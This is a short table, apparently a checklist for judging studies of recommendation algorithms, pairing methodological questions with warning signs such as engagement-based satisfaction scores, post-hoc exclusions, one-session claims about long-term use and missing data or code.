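| Which reward assumption does the study test? | No possible result would have counted against it |
| How did it measure enjoyment? | A "satisfaction" score made from clicks or watch time |
| Which items did people judge? | Only popular items, or none of the new algorithm's top picks |
| Who took part? | Only enthusiasts, or an online sample with no checks for AI agents |
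| What could have influenced the answers? | Visible predictions, leading questions, or pay that depends on opinions |
| What did the researchers assign at random? | An analysis that treats one person's ratings as independent |
| Whom did they exclude, and when? | Exclusions after assignment, with no numbers for each group |
| What else differed between the conditions? | Different days, item ages or positions in the session |
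| How precise is the result? | "No significant difference" reported as "no difference", or a margin chosen afterwards |
| How much enjoyment did people lose? | Only a correlation between the signal and the ratings |
| How long did the study last? | Claims about months of use based on one session |
| Did anyone check the result after launch? | Only engagement was measured, or nobody stayed on the old version |
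| Can outsiders verify it? | No advance plan, data or code, especially if the company profits from the result |
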